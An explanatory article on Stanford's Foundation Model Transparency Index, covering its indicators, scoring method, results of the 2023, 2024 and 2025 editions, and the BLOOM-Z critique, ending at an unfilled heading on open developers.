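# Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

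## How the Index works and what its first edition found in October 2023

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Index) scores AI companies out of 100 for how much each tells the public about the way it builds, releases and monitors its main model. Researchers at Stanford University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Princeton University published the first edition in October 2023. Further editions followed in May 2024 and December 2025.

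A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. Chatbots run on foundation models, as do the best-known image generators. The Index scores each developer (a company or project that builds a foundation model) on a single model, its flagship.

### Who made it and why

Rishi Bommasani, then a doctoral student at Stanford, started the project with Percy Liang, director of the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), and they brought together a team of eight. In *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the announcement from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Bommasani argued that companies were becoming more secretive just as more people came to depend on their models. The team's main example was GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. OpenAI had stated in its technical report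 that it would give no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method.

In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) feared a repeat of what had happened with social media platforms, which had kept quiet about how they moderated posts and shared user data. They link that silence to the massacres of Rohingya people in Myanmar and to the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. With foundation models, the open questions concerned copyright, data workers' pay, energy use and bias. Bommasani said that regulators who lack the basic facts "can't even pose the right questions".

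The team modeled the Index on the composite indexes common in the social sciences. The United Nations ranks countries on its Human Development Index by combining simpler measures, and Ranking Digital Rights does something similar for technology companies. Earlier transparency schemes in AI had mostly offered developers a template to fill in, and uptake was uneven. Bommasani and colleagues did the assessments themselves, partly to avoid that problem and partly because they hoped public comparison with competitors would push companies to publish more.

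An advisory board of five joined to guide later editions: the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the legal scholar Daniel Ho, the political philosopher Danielle Allen, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the board advises on measuring transparency and on computing and presenting the scores. A Stanford grant program and Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organization, helped pay for the first edition. The researchers also disclosed their ties to the industry. Liang had co-founded an AI company, Together AI, which the Index did not score. Sayash Kapoor had worked at Meta until 2020, Shayne Longpre had links to Google and Cohere, and both Longpre and Bommasani had contributed to BLOOM, on which one of the ten models the team scored was based.

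### The 100 indicators

Each indicator is a yes-or-no question about disclosure, and each yes earns one point. The team drew its 100 indicators from AI research and from reporting practices in social media. It sorted them into three groups, ranging from what goes into building a model to the model's effects, and divided those groups into 23 subdomains.

| Group | Indicators | Subdomains (number of indicators) |
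|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 32 | Data (10), Data Labor (7), Compute (7), Methods (4), Data Access (2), Data Mitigations (2) |
| Model | 33 | Risks (7), Model Basics (6), Capabilities (5), Model Mitigations (5), Model Access (3), Limitations (3), Trustworthiness (2), Inference (2) |
| Downstream | 35 | Distribution (7), Impact (7), Usage Policy (5), Model Behavior Policy (3), User Data Protection (3), Model Updates (3), Feedback (3), User Interface (2), Downstream Documentation (2) |

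Upstream indicators cover what goes into building a model. For "Data sources", a developer must name the websites, databases or suppliers its training data came from; "sourced from the Internet" does not score. For "Wages", it must disclose what the people who write or label training data are paid, and for "Compute usage", how much computation the training took, to one significant figure.

Model indicators concern the finished model. To meet "Input modality", a developer only has to disclose whether the model takes in text, images or something else. "Model size" requires the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. "Intentional harm evaluation" is harder to meet because the developer must have rigorously tested how far the model could help with things like fraud or disinformation, and published the results by the time of release.

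The downstream group covers release, use and effects. This includes whether the developer explains how users can appeal when it penalizes them for breaking its rules, whether it says how many people its model affects, and whether it offers any redress to users who come to harm.

Every indicator carries the same weight, so a developer gains as much by stating that its model takes text as input as by revealing its training compute. A topic's weight depends on how many indicators the team divided it into, so Data is worth ten points and Data Access two. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that some indicators are very generous, and they usually gave the full point when a disclosure deserved about half.

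The indicators also measure transparency separately from good conduct. A developer earns the point for wages by disclosing what it pays its data workers, even if that is one cent an hour, while a developer that pays $20 an hour gets no point if it doesn't disclose the wage. For many indicators, a developer can also score by stating that it does not do the thing in question. The 2024 edition used the same 100 indicators, and the team rewrote most of them for 2025.

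### How the team scored ten companies

The UK's competition regulator had counted 160 foundation models from more than 50 organizations by September 2023. The Index team chose ten developers, looking for influence, variety (open and closed, large and small, text and images) and established companies that it could follow over the years. Seven of the ten had their headquarters in the United States. The team writes that some developers in East Asia were important enough to include but often published too little for anyone to attempt a score. The sample is therefore biased toward companies that already met a minimum level of openness, and the averages leave out some of the most secretive developers.

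For each company, the team then chose a flagship, the model it judged most prominent or most capable. (In later editions, companies chose with the team's advice, weighing the resources spent, the model's capabilities and its impact on society.) Hugging Face was an awkward case because it mainly hosts other people's models, and its flagship, BLOOMZ, came from BigScience, an open research collaboration it had led. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI soon attacked the Index as misleading about transparency.

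The scorers used only information that developers themselves had made public by September 15, 2023. For each indicator, they used Google to search the company's own website for a fixed set of keywords. To find out about GPT-4's energy use, for instance, they searched OpenAI's site for the model's name with "energy" and then with "efficien". They used a private browser window so that their search history would not affect the results. They read the first ten hits, stopping once a single document settled the matter, and saved an archived copy. Kevin Klyman, who co-led the project, told Stanford HAI that if a search this rigorous found nothing, the company had not been transparent on the point. This standard is defensible, but it makes transparency depend partly on how easily outsiders can find the information.

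Two researchers independently scored each developer on each indicator, recording their source and justification. Ten developers and 100 indicators made 1,000 decisions, and the pairs agreed on 85.2% of them. They discussed the other 148 until they agreed on a score. Most of these disagreements arose because one researcher had overlooked a document or the two had interpreted a definition differently.

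Some of that agreement is luck, since two people handing out ones and zeros at random will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa was 0.67, conventionally labeled "substantial", on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Working backwards gives an expected chance agreement of about 55%.

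*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports raw agreement rates for the later editions of 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025. These are good rates for judgments of this kind, and they mean that two members of the same team, using the same definitions, mostly read the evidence alike. But both scorers can miss the same document or agree on how to apply a badly chosen indicator. Agreement also doesn't show whether a company's statements are true, because the scorers worked from the company's own account. The rise in 2025 is hard to interpret because the indicators had changed.

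The team then sent each company its 100 scores, with sources and justifications, and gave it two business weeks to object and point to any documents the team had missed. All ten replied, and eight contested particular scores (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Hugging Face, Inflection, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI). On average, these eight challenged 8.75 scores each and gained a net 1.25 points out of 100. The team had promised to keep the correspondence private, so it published these averages but not the individual disputes. It does say that many objections came from misunderstanding an indicator or the reason for a score, and that it clarified its definitions and justifications in response.

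Anyone can check the outcome. The public Foundation Model Transparency Index repository holds the indicator definitions and the scores.

### One indicator from definition to score

Indicator 39, "External model access protocol", gives an idea of how fine the judgments are. Its definition reads: "Is a protocol for granting external entities access to the model disclosed?" The scoring notes explain that a protocol means the steps, requirements and considerations involved in letting outsiders use the model. To earn the point, a developer has to disclose the key details, including:

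- where outsiders can ask for access, for example through a form;
- explicit criteria for choosing among them;
- a clear decision within a stated and reasonable time.

OpenAI did not disclose the inner workings of GPT-4, but it ran an access program for researchers. The program had a request form, published acceptance criteria, and an expected response time of four to six weeks. This covered every item in the notes, so OpenAI got the point.

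Anthropic got none for its model Claude 2. The scorers consulted an Anthropic page for early access, so people could apparently request it. Bommasani and colleagues explain that several closed developers had access forms, but that the forms often left out how the developer would assess and grant an application. Anthropic's page presumably left this out too.

The Index awarded the point for a clearer procedure, not for wider access. Both companies let outsiders query their models and earned the separate point for doing so, but neither let anyone download its model. Meta, which did offer its model for download, also scored on indicator 39.

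### The scores of October 2023

The average score was 37 out of 100. In the table, "open" means anyone could download the model's trained parameters, and "closed" means they could not.

| Developer | Flagship model | Release | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) | Total, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 | Open | 14 | 22 | 18 | 54 |
| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ | Open | 21 | 16 | 16 | 53 |
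| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Closed | 7 | 20 | 21 | 48 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | Open | 16 | 13 | 18 | 47 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | Closed | 6 | 15 | 19 | 40 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Closed | 5 | 15 | 16 | 36 |
| Cohere | Command | Closed | 3 | 16 | 15 | 34 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | Closed | 0 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Inflection | Inflection-1 | Closed | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Amazon | Titan Text | Closed | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

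Companies with similar total scores can disclose very different information. OpenAI and Stability AI finished one point apart, but Stability AI published far more about what went into its model, and OpenAI made up the difference mainly by reporting more about evaluations and risks.

Most of the spread comes from the upstream indicators, where the average developer scored 7.2 of 32 points and three developers scored zero. Open developers averaged 53% on these indicators and closed developers 9%. This is perhaps to be expected, since the open developers give away their models and, in two cases, their training data. Closed developers run the services through which people reach their models, so they can see how the models are used. Many indicators are easier for them to satisfy, according to the team's launch post, *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023). It is more surprising,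 then, that they averaged 43% on downstream indicators, against 49% for open developers. The sample included only three open developers, all well funded, so Bommasani and colleagues warn against extending the pattern to open developers in general.

Companies also disclosed more about their models' capabilities, where they earned 62% of the available points, than about risks (24%) or measures to reduce those risks (26%). Impact scored lowest of the 13 large subdomains the paper compares, at 11%. No developer disclosed how many people its model affected, or in which countries or industries.

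The authors put most weight on the finding that, for 82 of the 100 indicators, at least one developer met the requirement. A company that matched the best practice on every indicator would therefore have scored 82, whereas the top scorer had 54. They argue from this that more disclosure is feasible and unlikely to seriously damage a business, because competitors already disclose the same things and continue to operate.

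Of the 82 indicators that at least one developer met, 11 were met by only one. According to the paper's score tables, that developer was Hugging Face for six of the 11: the sources of its data, how it selected them, who employed the data workers, where they lived, what it did about copyrighted material, and how it decided on release. (Hugging Face has the copyright point in the table, although according to the paper's text no company earned it.) Its model, BLOOMZ, came from a research collaboration that set out to be open and had volunteers supplying data, so it is weak evidence of what a commercial developer can reveal without harming its business. Without Hugging Face the count drops to 76, still far above any company's score. However, a few of the remaining indicators would require major concessions from a closed company. For example, it could earn the point for full access to the model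 only by releasing the parameters, which would mean it was no longer closed.

Eighteen indicators were not met by any developer: six upstream, four on the model and eight downstream. They include the copyright status of the training data, the amount of compute used, rigorous tests of intentional harm, and means of redress for users. Seven indicators were met by all ten developers, including stating what kind of input the model accepts and publishing terms of service. Those seven account for more than half of Amazon's 12 points.

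## The 2024 and 2025 editions, and why scores rose and then fell

The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then dropped to 41 in December 2025. Over the same period, the Index team changed how it gathered information, which companies it scored and, in 2025, most of the questions. These changes account for some of the movement in scores.

### A standard report for every company

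For the first edition, the team searched companies' websites for information on its 100 indicators. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers publish this information themselves, in regular reports with a fixed set of entries, one for each indicator.

The idea came from social media and telecommunications. In 2010 Google began publishing figures on government requests to remove content or hand over information. 88 technology companies had issued such reports by 2021. New voluntary reporting by the major platforms has since declined steeply, and X no longer updates its transparency page.

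The proposal set out six principles, based on what these reports did well and badly. The better ones gathered information in one place, arranged it under predictable headings and gave readers enough context to understand it. But the companies chose what to include, which let them report what suited them. They also used different formats and measures, so readers could hardly compare platforms, and they often didn't explain how they had calculated a figure. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a list of contents set independently of the companies, a standard form and an account of the methods behind each number.

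They gave an example from AI of why methods matter. Google had compared its model Gemini directly with GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, but had prompted Gemini in a more elaborate way. A reader who saw only the two scores would not have known that the prompting differed.

The 100 indicators could serve as the independent list. Companies could leave an indicator unanswered, but Bommasani and colleagues asked them to keep its entry in the report so that readers could see the gap, and to justify the omission where they could. They compiled an example report from the disclosures of nine developers, because most developers gave no information on more than half of the indicators. The example still had no information on the 18 indicators that no developer had met.

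### The rise of May 2024

When the proposal came out in February 2024, companies were already writing the first such reports. The team had approached 19 developers over the winter, and 14 agreed to report on the same 100 indicators used in 2023. Cohere and Inflection, which the first edition had scored, did not take part, and neither did 01.AI, Databricks or xAI.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) explains why the team began asking companies for information instead of searching for it themselves. A search can miss documents, and what it finds may answer the question only indirectly, which makes scoring more subjective. It also finds only what a company has already published, whereas a request gives the company a chance to publish more. The most fundamental reason, according to the paper, is that searching added a great deal to the work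 of producing the Index. After the first round of scoring, the team exchanged emails and held video calls with the companies for several weeks, during which companies could still add information.

The average score was 57.93, and the top score rose from 54 to 85. The 85 went to BigCode, an open research collaboration supported by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, for StarCoder, a model for writing computer code. The startup Adept had the lowest score, 33. Of the 100 indicators, 96 were now met by at least one developer, up from 82.

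Much of this information was new to the public. Developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Not every new disclosure was detailed enough to earn a point, but together they added 14.2 points to the average score. Without them, the average would have been about 43.7, less than seven points above the 2023 figure, so about two-thirds of the rise came from information that companies released during the Index process. The change in the sample also raised the average slightly. Without Cohere and Inflection, which scored 34 and 21, the 2023 average would have been 39.4.

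AI21 Labs and OpenAI responded very differently to the same request. The team scored each company on the same model and indicators as in 2023, so changes in either can't explain the difference.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells language models to businesses, raised its score for Jurassic-2 from 25 to 75. It released the model's first model card (a document describing a model and its uses) and estimated the carbon emissions from training at 200 to 300 tonnes. New information accounted for roughly half of the 75 points, so about a dozen of the 50 points gained must have come from material that was already public when the second edition began. The 2023 search may have overlooked some of it.

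OpenAI's score for GPT-4 rose from 48 to 49. It gained the point by explaining that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was not accurate enough, which implied that it could not detect text from GPT-4. Meta, the only other company with an unchanged model, gained six points.

So the new method explains most of the rise, but it worked by getting companies to publish more, and outsiders did learn things. Writer, a US company that sells AI to businesses, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of energy. (Its figures don't quite fit together. That many chips running for 74 days makes 1.8 million chip-hours, while Writer reported 910,000.)

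Some of the gains were easy to earn. The most new information was about data labor, mainly because several companies earned points by stating that they had not used any.

Self-reporting also introduced biases. Companies now chose their own flagship models, and Bommasani and colleagues concede that they could not rule out a company picking its best-documented model instead of its most important one. Self-reporting could also lower scores, because a company got no point for anything it did not claim in its report. In 2023, the searchers had sometimes found information that qualified for a point even though the company did not think it was sufficient.

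### Fewer volunteers in 2025

The team contacted 23 companies in April 2025 for the third edition. Seven agreed to write reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. All seven had also done so in 2024. On the Index's results page, Bommasani and colleagues report a participation rate of 30%, down from 74% the year before.

To include the most important of the other developers, the team wrote reports on six of them from public documents. It chose Anthropic and xAI for their leading models, DeepSeek and Alibaba as the main Chinese developers, Midjourney for image generation, and Mistral to represent Europe. Anthropic and Mistral had written their own reports in 2024.

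That left ten companies, of which Wan and colleagues name nine. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. Wan and colleagues report some of the reasons without naming the companies that gave them. One company did not see itself as an AI developer, another said its team was too busy to prepare a report, and a third thought this type of transparency was not appropriate for a business that sells to other businesses. That last objection is hard to accept, since the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses. In 2024, some developers told the team they were taking part because their customers had asked about transparency.

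### An AI agent joins the search

To prepare its six reports, the team went back to searching by hand and also used an AI agent, a program in which a language model runs searches and reads the results. The agent used Claude 4, made by Anthropic, which was one of the six companies, so in that case the model was gathering evidence about its own developer. The agent could make up to ten searches per indicator, restricted to each company's own sites and pages, and could extract text from PDFs.

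Members of the team then compared the agent's findings with their own. On average, the agent found relevant information the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on eight. The first number was higher for five companies, and the two were equal for Alibaba.

| Average number of indicators per company | Agent found more | Humans found more |
|---|---|---|
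| Upstream | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Model | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Downstream | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| All | 13.0 | 8.0 |

Wan and colleagues suggest that information about how a company built its model tends to be deep inside a few technical documents, which humans read more carefully than the agent did. Information about policies and use is scattered across many web pages, where the agent had the advantage.

The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and it often took expert knowledge to tell the difference. The team checked everything the agent found and assigned all the scores itself. The comparison was not judged independently, because the judges belonged to the team whose work was being compared. Still, it shows that careful human searchers miss quite a lot. The 2023 scores relied on a human search, so they were probably somewhat too low, although companies then had a chance to point out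 what the team had missed.

All 13 companies received draft scores, including those that had not written a report. Scores changed far more at this stage than in 2023, when the companies that contested scores gained a net 1.25 points on average. In 2025, companies on average clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points between the draft and the final version. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A company's score now depends a good deal on how much work it puts into responding to the draft.

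### A different set of questions

The 2025 edition still had 100 indicators, but only nine were unchanged. Another 36 revised, merged or split old ones, and 55 were new, including questions on synthetic training data and on how a company protects whistleblowers.

The team wanted to stop giving points for disclosures that contained little useful information. Under one old indicator, a company could earn a point with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities" of its model. The new version requires "a list of capabilities that were specifically optimized for during post-training", the stage in which a developer refines a model after its initial training. A phrase as broad as "text generation" is no longer enough. Seven of the 13 companies met the new requirement.

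Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies now have to name only the five largest data sources of each type. If a company lacks a figure because a supplier holds it, as often happens with the energy use of rented computers, it can get the point by saying so and naming the supplier. Wan and colleagues don't estimate the net effect. The new set is probably harder overall, since setting a higher standard was one of their stated aims, but nobody has scored the same disclosures against both sets.

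### The scores of December 2025

The 2025 scores describe each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Stanford CRFM (2025) has published all 13 reports.

| Developer | Flagship model, 2025 | Report written by | Score, 2024 | Score, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 75 | 66 | −9 |
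| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Index team | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Index team | – | 32 | – |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Index team | – | 26 | – |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Index team | 55 | 18 | −37 |
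| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Index team | – | 14 | – |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Index team | – | 14 | – |

These scores average 40.69, the figure that Wan and colleagues report. (One passage of their preprint has 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, which would not produce that average. The paper came out in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (Wan and colleagues) in 2026.)

IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition. It got every upstream point and is the only company that described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it.

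### How much of the fall is real

Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), a short news item, described the new average as "a significant decline from last year". Stanford HAI's longer announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), notes that the criteria had changed. The set of companies had also changed, which matters more than a reader would guess from the headline.

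Nine companies appear in both editions. In alphabetical order, from AI21 Labs to Writer, their averages are:

2024: (75 + 41 + 51 + 47 + 64 + 60 + 55 + 49 + 56) / 9 = 498 / 9 ≈ 55.3

2025: (66 + 39 + 46 + 41 + 95 + 31 + 18 + 35 + 72) / 9 = 443 / 9 ≈ 49.2

These nine developers' scores fell by about 6 points on average, while the overall average fell by 17. The other 11 points come from the change in the sample. The five developers that dropped out after 2024, including the makers of StarCoder, had averaged 62.6, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5. None of the newcomers had a 2024 score, so their low results don't show that any developer became less transparent.

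The 6-point fall is the net result of large gains and large losses. Without Meta and Mistral, the average of the remaining seven companies rises slightly, from 54.7 to 56.3. Without IBM and Writer, the two that improved, it falls from 54 to 39.4. Seven of the nine companies lost points, and the median change was a loss of six, so the small average decline isn't due to just one or two companies. But all of these comparisons are between scores on two different sets of questions.

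Mistral lost the most points and is the hardest case to interpret. In 2024 it wrote its own report on Mistral 7B, a model that anyone could download. In 2025 the Index team wrote the report, and the flagship was a closed model. Mistral lost all 15 of its upstream points. Some of that loss must reflect a real change in what the company released, but some may be information Mistral would have supplied had it taken part.

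The firmest evidence of a decline comes from companies that answered a similar question in both years and said less the second time. Wan and colleagues give several examples:

- AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In 2025 it gave no figure for the size of its data. It also stopped disclosing its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions.
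- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and named no provider in 2025.
- Meta reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips for Llama 2. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total computing time, but not the number of chips.
- Amazon had described how it would notify customers of new model versions and give them time to switch. In 2025 it wrote that it did not publicly disclose its versioning protocols for the Nova models.

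All four companies wrote their own reports in both years, so their lower scores cannot be due to researchers missing published information. The companies disclosed less about their new models, though they did not retract what they had published about older ones. Meta cut back the most, releasing no technical report for Llama 4, whereas its Llama 2 report had specified, for example, which kinds of harmful content Meta wanted the model to avoid.

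These examples aren't a full count, so we can't use them to work out how much of the 6 points is a real loss of information. But they show that several large developers, most clearly Meta, became less open about their newest models. The six companies scored in every edition averaged 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, so they have kept some of their 2024 gain, although Meta and OpenAI have fallen from the top two places in this group to the bottom two.

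A fourth edition that kept the 2025 indicators would make scores much easier to compare. Wan and colleagues mention an edition for 2026, but it does not appear to have come out by early December.

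## The dispute over BLOOM-Z and whether the score measures transparency

The most detailed criticism of the Index came from people with ties to BLOOM-Z (spelled BLOOMZ in the Index's tables), one of the first ten models and the one for which Hugging Face was scored in 2023. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023) appeared on October 26, 2023, shortly after the first edition. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher, wrote it with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron. The four disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. EleutherAI also published the paper, and its version now includes corrections.

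### The case against the Index

The critics' main objection is that the Index does not distinguish models from services. Researchers build a model once, describe it in a paper and release it under a license, whereas a company that sells access to a model runs a continuing service with customers, terms and enforcement. The critics argue that many of the 2023 indicators make sense only for a service, such as whether the developer explains its penalties to users, whether users can appeal, and whether they learn that they are dealing with AI.

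People download BLOOM-Z and run it themselves, so there are no accounts to suspend and Hugging Face can't count its users. The critics add that secretly monitoring those users would betray their trust. The critics also found more than ten questions that don't apply to any openly licensed research model. In their view, the Index actually measures how well a company documents a commercial product.

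The critics also dispute what earns points. Machine learning researchers usually call a project transparent if it releases its model, data and evaluation procedures, because outsiders can then check its claims. In 2023, releasing the model's weights earned one of the 100 points, for full access, and access to the data earned two. The critics estimate that a project that concentrated on such releases could score as low as 30.

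A company could earn many points by hiring staff to write something for every indicator, without changing its conduct or publishing anything useful. The critics call this "pay-to-win" and expect it to favor large companies over research groups. They also object to awarding points for writing about possible harms, arguing that a gun maker does not become more transparent by handing out pamphlets on firearm injuries.

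### BLOOM-Z beside GPT-4

BLOOM-Z scored 53 in 2023 and GPT-4 scored 48. The critics rescored BLOOM-Z and arrived at 85 (87 in the original post). Bommasani and colleagues give percentages for the 13 largest subdomains, which convert into these points:

| Subdomain, 2023 | Points available | BLOOM-Z | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Data Labor | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Compute | 7 | 1 | 1 |
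| Methods | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Model Basics | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Model Access | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Capabilities | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Risks | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Model Mitigations | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Distribution | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Usage Policy | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Feedback | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Impact | 7 | 1 | 1 |

BLOOM-Z leads by 15 points on data, data labor, methods, model basics and model access, but trails by 10 on risks, mitigations and usage policy. The other subdomains cancel out, leaving it five points ahead overall. Someone who wanted to reproduce or study a model would find BLOOM-Z far more transparent than the totals suggest. This is good evidence for the critics' view that the total mixes different things.

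The critics' individual complaints vary in strength. One concerns the indicator "Hardware owner", for which BLOOM-Z got no point. The critics reply that the BLOOM-Z paper names the owner and that the model's documentation links to the paper near the top. If so, the scorers probably missed it, though they may have found the wording too indirect. In the 2024 edition's paper, Bommasani and colleagues use this indicator to explain that a developer must name the owner explicitly, even if the answer seems obvious. They don't say whether this was the problem with BLOOM-Z.

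The dispute over licenses is about interpretation. BLOOM-Z lost points for not stating which users and model behaviors are permitted, restricted or prohibited. The critics say that its RAIL license covers this, and that BLOOM-Z wrongly lost at least seven points because of problems of this kind. It is hard to see why a binding license should count for less than a company's terms of service. The argument is weaker for model behavior, since a license restricts what people do with a model, not what the model will produce.

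The critics are right that nobody can know how many people a freely downloadable model affects. But no developer earned the "Affected individuals" point in 2023, so the indicator lowered BLOOM-Z's score without hurting its position relative to GPT-4.

Part of the increase to 85 comes from correcting alleged mistakes, and part comes from making allowances for questions the critics consider unfair. They don't rescore GPT-4 in the same way, so BLOOM-Z's 85 and GPT-4's 48 were scored under different rules.

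### Replies and corrections

The Index team appears not to have published a separate rebuttal. Some of its answers are in the corrected post, which quotes its correspondence with the critics, and others are in the later papers.

The team replied that releasing weights helps a developer on six indicators: full access, access by query, the access protocol, the versioning protocol, the change log and the deprecation policy. The critics had claimed in their original post that the Index did not reward the release of weights at all. They corrected this and wrote that they regretted the oversight. They then pointed out that GPT-4 had earned five of the six points although OpenAI had not released its weights, which largely rebuts the team's reply. The team had also conceded in the first edition's paper that the release of weights, data and code "may be significantly underweighted".

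The critics also objected that more than ten questions assume a developer stores and sells user data, and said that BLOOM-Z had failed seven of them. (The user data protection subdomain has only three indicators, so they must have counted questions from elsewhere.) The team answered that a developer could earn such points by stating that it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to foresee and deny everything someone might later hold against them.

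The original post complained that BLOOM-Z had lost points for not disclosing where its data workers lived or what they earned. This was at least partly mistaken. According to the Index's tables, BLOOM-Z earned six of the seven points for data labor, including the one for location. EleutherAI's version of the post omits the complaint, although a later sentence still refers to it.

The critics also disagree with the choice of model. They would have scored BLOOM, the original model from the BigScience collaboration, which its makers built as a demonstration of transparency. They add that only four of the BLOOM-Z paper's 19 authors came from Hugging Face, while EleutherAI and Yale had three each. Bommasani and colleagues say they wanted to follow Hugging Face as a company over several years, and they used BigScience's logo in their charts to mark the difference.

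Lambert says that Shayne Longpre, one of the Index's authors, privately admitted the method had flaws. By this secondhand account, the team preferred to do something about transparency despite the possible problems.

In the 2024 edition, BigCode's StarCoder scored 85 on the same indicators, coincidentally the score the critics had proposed for BLOOM-Z. StarCoder earned all 12 points for risks and usage policy, where BLOOM-Z had earned one. So an open research project could satisfy many of the indicators that BLOOM-Z had missed. But StarCoder's developers wrote their own report, which BLOOM-Z's developers never had the chance to do.

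StarCoder still scored zero on model mitigations. Bommasani and colleagues note that open developers often miss these points because they don't explicitly state that they applied no mitigations. This supports the critics, since a developer can lose several points by leaving out one sentence. Some companies asked for a "Not Applicable" option in 2024, but the yes-or-no scoring didn't allow one.

In 2025, Wan and colleagues did several things differently that bear on the critique:

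- They scored no model from a research collaboration. Their rule of scoring only companies was not new, but the earlier editions had included BLOOM-Z and StarCoder through companies that took part in building them.
- A developer must now publish its code and prompts before an evaluation counts as reproducible by outsiders.
- They dropped the indicators on appeals and government inquiries, both of which the critics had singled out.
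- Lambert was one of three outside researchers whom they thank for reviewing the new indicators.

Leaving out research collaborations removes the unfairness to them, but the Index no longer shows how much more such projects may disclose. Artifacts still account for only four of the 100 points, one each for open weights, outside access to the data, a replicable description of the data, and code for training and running the model.

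### Does paperwork raise the score?

The table gives average scores for the 2025 reports, seven written by companies and six by the team, calculated from the final results. The number of developers is in brackets.

| 2025 edition | Company-written | Team-written | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight flagship | 64.0 (3) | 29.0 (2) | 50.0 (5) |
| Closed flagship | 46.8 (4) | 23.0 (4) | 34.9 (8) |
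| All developers | 54.1 (7) | 25.0 (6) | 40.7 (13) |

Company-written reports scored more than twice as high on average as those written by outsiders, and the gap appears among both open and closed developers. Wan and colleagues think the main reason is that companies can supply information that outsiders can't find. Few companies would otherwise publish an organization chart of the staff behind a model, for example. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only company-written reports earned any points, compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones.

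Companies that volunteer reports may also be more open to begin with. To check this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that require inherently public material, such as downloadable weights or terms of use. Writing a report can't raise a company's score much on these indicators, because the team would have found the evidence anyway. Companies that wrote reports still scored higher, with 4.6 points out of six against 3.5 for those that didn't.

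All 13 companies earned two of those points, for the change log and the terms of use. The averages on the other four indicators are therefore about 2.6 and 1.5, a proportionally large gap. This suggests that self-selection matters a good deal, though four indicators and 13 companies are too few to tell how much.

Anthropic did reasonably well without writing a report, scoring 46, higher than four of the seven companies that wrote their own. But it still put in effort by responding at length to the team's draft.

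Whether this effort amounts to gaming depends on what it produces. The team gave companies sample answers for the first time in 2025, and almost all of IBM's answers follow their format, as one would expect from a company working through a checklist. But IBM also made disclosures that a competitor could not match by hiring more writers. It gave a replicable description of its data and was the only company to release code for training and running its model.

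The prediction that large companies would buy their way to the top has not come true. Amazon, Google and Meta could easily afford the staff, but they scored between 31 and 41, while the much smaller AI21 Labs and Writer scored 66 and 72. On the final scores, the six companies that Wan and colleagues class as established technology firms average 41.0 and the seven startups 40.4. (The paper's text gives 46.4 and 35.6, which do not match the final scores for those groups.)

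A weaker version of the charge has more support. Wan and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, scored considerably worse than the other developers on upstream indicators and slightly better on downstream ones. They attribute this to members guarding information about how they build models but having the resources to write policies, which account for many of the downstream points. The critics had complained about this kind of imbalance in 2023.

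### Do open developers disclose more?

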